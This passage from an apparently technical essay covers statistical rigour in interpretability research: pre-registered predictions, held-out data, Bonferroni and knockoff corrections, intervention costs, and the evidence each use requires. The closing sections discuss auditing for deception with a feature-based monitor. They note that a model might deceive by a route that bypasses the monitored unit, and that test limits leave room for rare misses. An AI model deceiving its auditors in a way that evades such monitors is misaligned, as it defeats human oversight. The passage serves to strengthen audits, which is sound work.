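A description such as "law" is easy to defend after an experiment, because almost any list of promoted words has some connection with law. The researcher should write down the prediction first, including the prompts, the intervention strengths, the controls and the size of change that counts. For the *court* unit, the prediction might be that setting the unit to its usual activation will make *house* and *yard* at least ten times as likely as random directions do, while leaving at least 90% of answers intact.

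A rule set in advance can still be a bad one. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screening rule missed their own disclaimer feature. But because they had set the rule beforehand, readers can see that it failed.

A claim that a simplified model is faithful to the original also means little unless it specifies the kind of intervention tested. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of it by swapping hidden activations between images in both. The two gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

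The test should also use data that neither the explainer nor whoever selected the unit has seen. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of the data to train SAEs on two Pythia models, 20% to interpret the features and 20% for interventions. It matched each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. It then tested whether ablating the feature harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors.

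Of 405 strongly associated features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The association was therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but too unreliable to replace the test. Because the association was with the model's next token, descriptions based only on the input might do worse. Some features that failed may have had duplicates, or effects too small for the test to detect.

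### Testing many units

At a 5% threshold, a unit with no effect still has a 5% chance of passing. If a researcher tests 100 such units, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99\%$. A report on only the best unit would look convincing even though none of the 100 has any effect.

At a 5% significance threshold, much more than 5% of the units that pass can be false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units have a real effect and the test detects 80 of them. Of the 900 units with no effect, 45 (5%) also pass, so 45 of the 125 passing units (36%) are false positives.

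The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 units it becomes 0.05%, and the expected number of false positives falls from 5 to 0.05. This requires more data, though not 100 times as much. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of runs needed to estimate an average to within $\varepsilon$, with error probability $\delta$:

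$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one unit needs 738 runs. Correcting for 100 units raises this to 1,659 runs per unit.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of runs beforehand. Looking at the results every 100 runs and stopping when they seem good is another form of multiple testing. Asiaee recommends confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, although these intervals can't show that the score measures the right thing. One type that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 102 runs to show that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small recovered at least 90% of a behaviour, while a simpler type needed 1,875.

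Other corrections limit the share of discoveries that are false, rather than the chance of making any false discovery. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of features that keep the correlations between them but contain no additional information about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its copy. With a limit of 10% false discoveries, 129 of 512 very active features in Pythia-70M met this standard for predicting the sentiment of film reviews.

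A feature can fail because the data are too few or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise doesn't follow. The guarantee also relies on a Gaussian approximation, which fits SAE activations poorly because most of them are zero. However well the correction works, the 129 features have passed only a test of association with sentiment, not a test of causal effect.

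### Cost, and how much proof a use requires

Scoring on recorded text can cover millions of units because one forward pass records all their activations. Interventions usually need a separate forward pass for each unit and prompt, which Sharkey and colleagues say can take a prohibitive amount of compute for SAE features. Ablating a million features on 100 prompts each would take 100 million passes.

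Gradients can estimate the effect of steering each feature in a layer from one forward and one backward pass per prompt, so screening the whole layer on 100 prompts takes 100 of each. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, these estimates nearly always had the right sign when the steering strength was scaled to a feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that strength, most estimates were off by more than half of the measured effect.

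A gradient screen would also miss the duplicated *court* unit if it used only passages with *court*, because the unit's partner is already active in them and a small change in the unit makes no difference. The gradient could reveal the effect on passages without the word, so the screen should include both kinds of passage.

The full procedure is practical only for a few units. With 200 passages and four strengths, steering along one unit's direction and ten random directions takes $200 \times 4 \times 11 = 8{,}800$ runs, and the other steps add a few thousand. Researchers can use scores and gradients to choose candidates from the whole set, ablate several thousand of them, and reserve the full procedure for those that matter most.

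*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) labels each feature by the tests it has passed. A feature associated with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if the association holds on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests. A database of descriptions could use similar labels.

How much testing a unit's description needs depends on its intended use. A validated association is enough for searching a collection of documents, provided the test data resemble the collection.

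Using a feature for steering requires evidence of how it changes the model's output, tested for side effects as well as the intended change, on the kinds of prompts and at the strengths that people will use. What activates the feature matters much less, and a wrong description of it may do no harm. It is more important to compare steering with simpler methods, because if a prompt produces the same change more reliably, there is little reason to steer, however accurate the description.

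A safety audit needs the most evidence, particularly if auditors treat an inactive unit as a sign that the model is safe. For example, they might conclude that a model is not deceiving anyone because a unit described as *deception* is inactive. To justify that conclusion, they need to know that the unit becomes active whenever the model deceives, including in unfamiliar situations, and that the model cannot deceive by a route that bypasses the unit. Top-activating examples provide no evidence of either, since they show only cases in which the unit was active.

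Even a long run of successful tests leaves room for rare failures. If a unit detects deception in all of $n$ independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 300 cases it could still miss 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases. The limit applies only to the kinds of deception in the test cases, which the auditors had to know how to produce.
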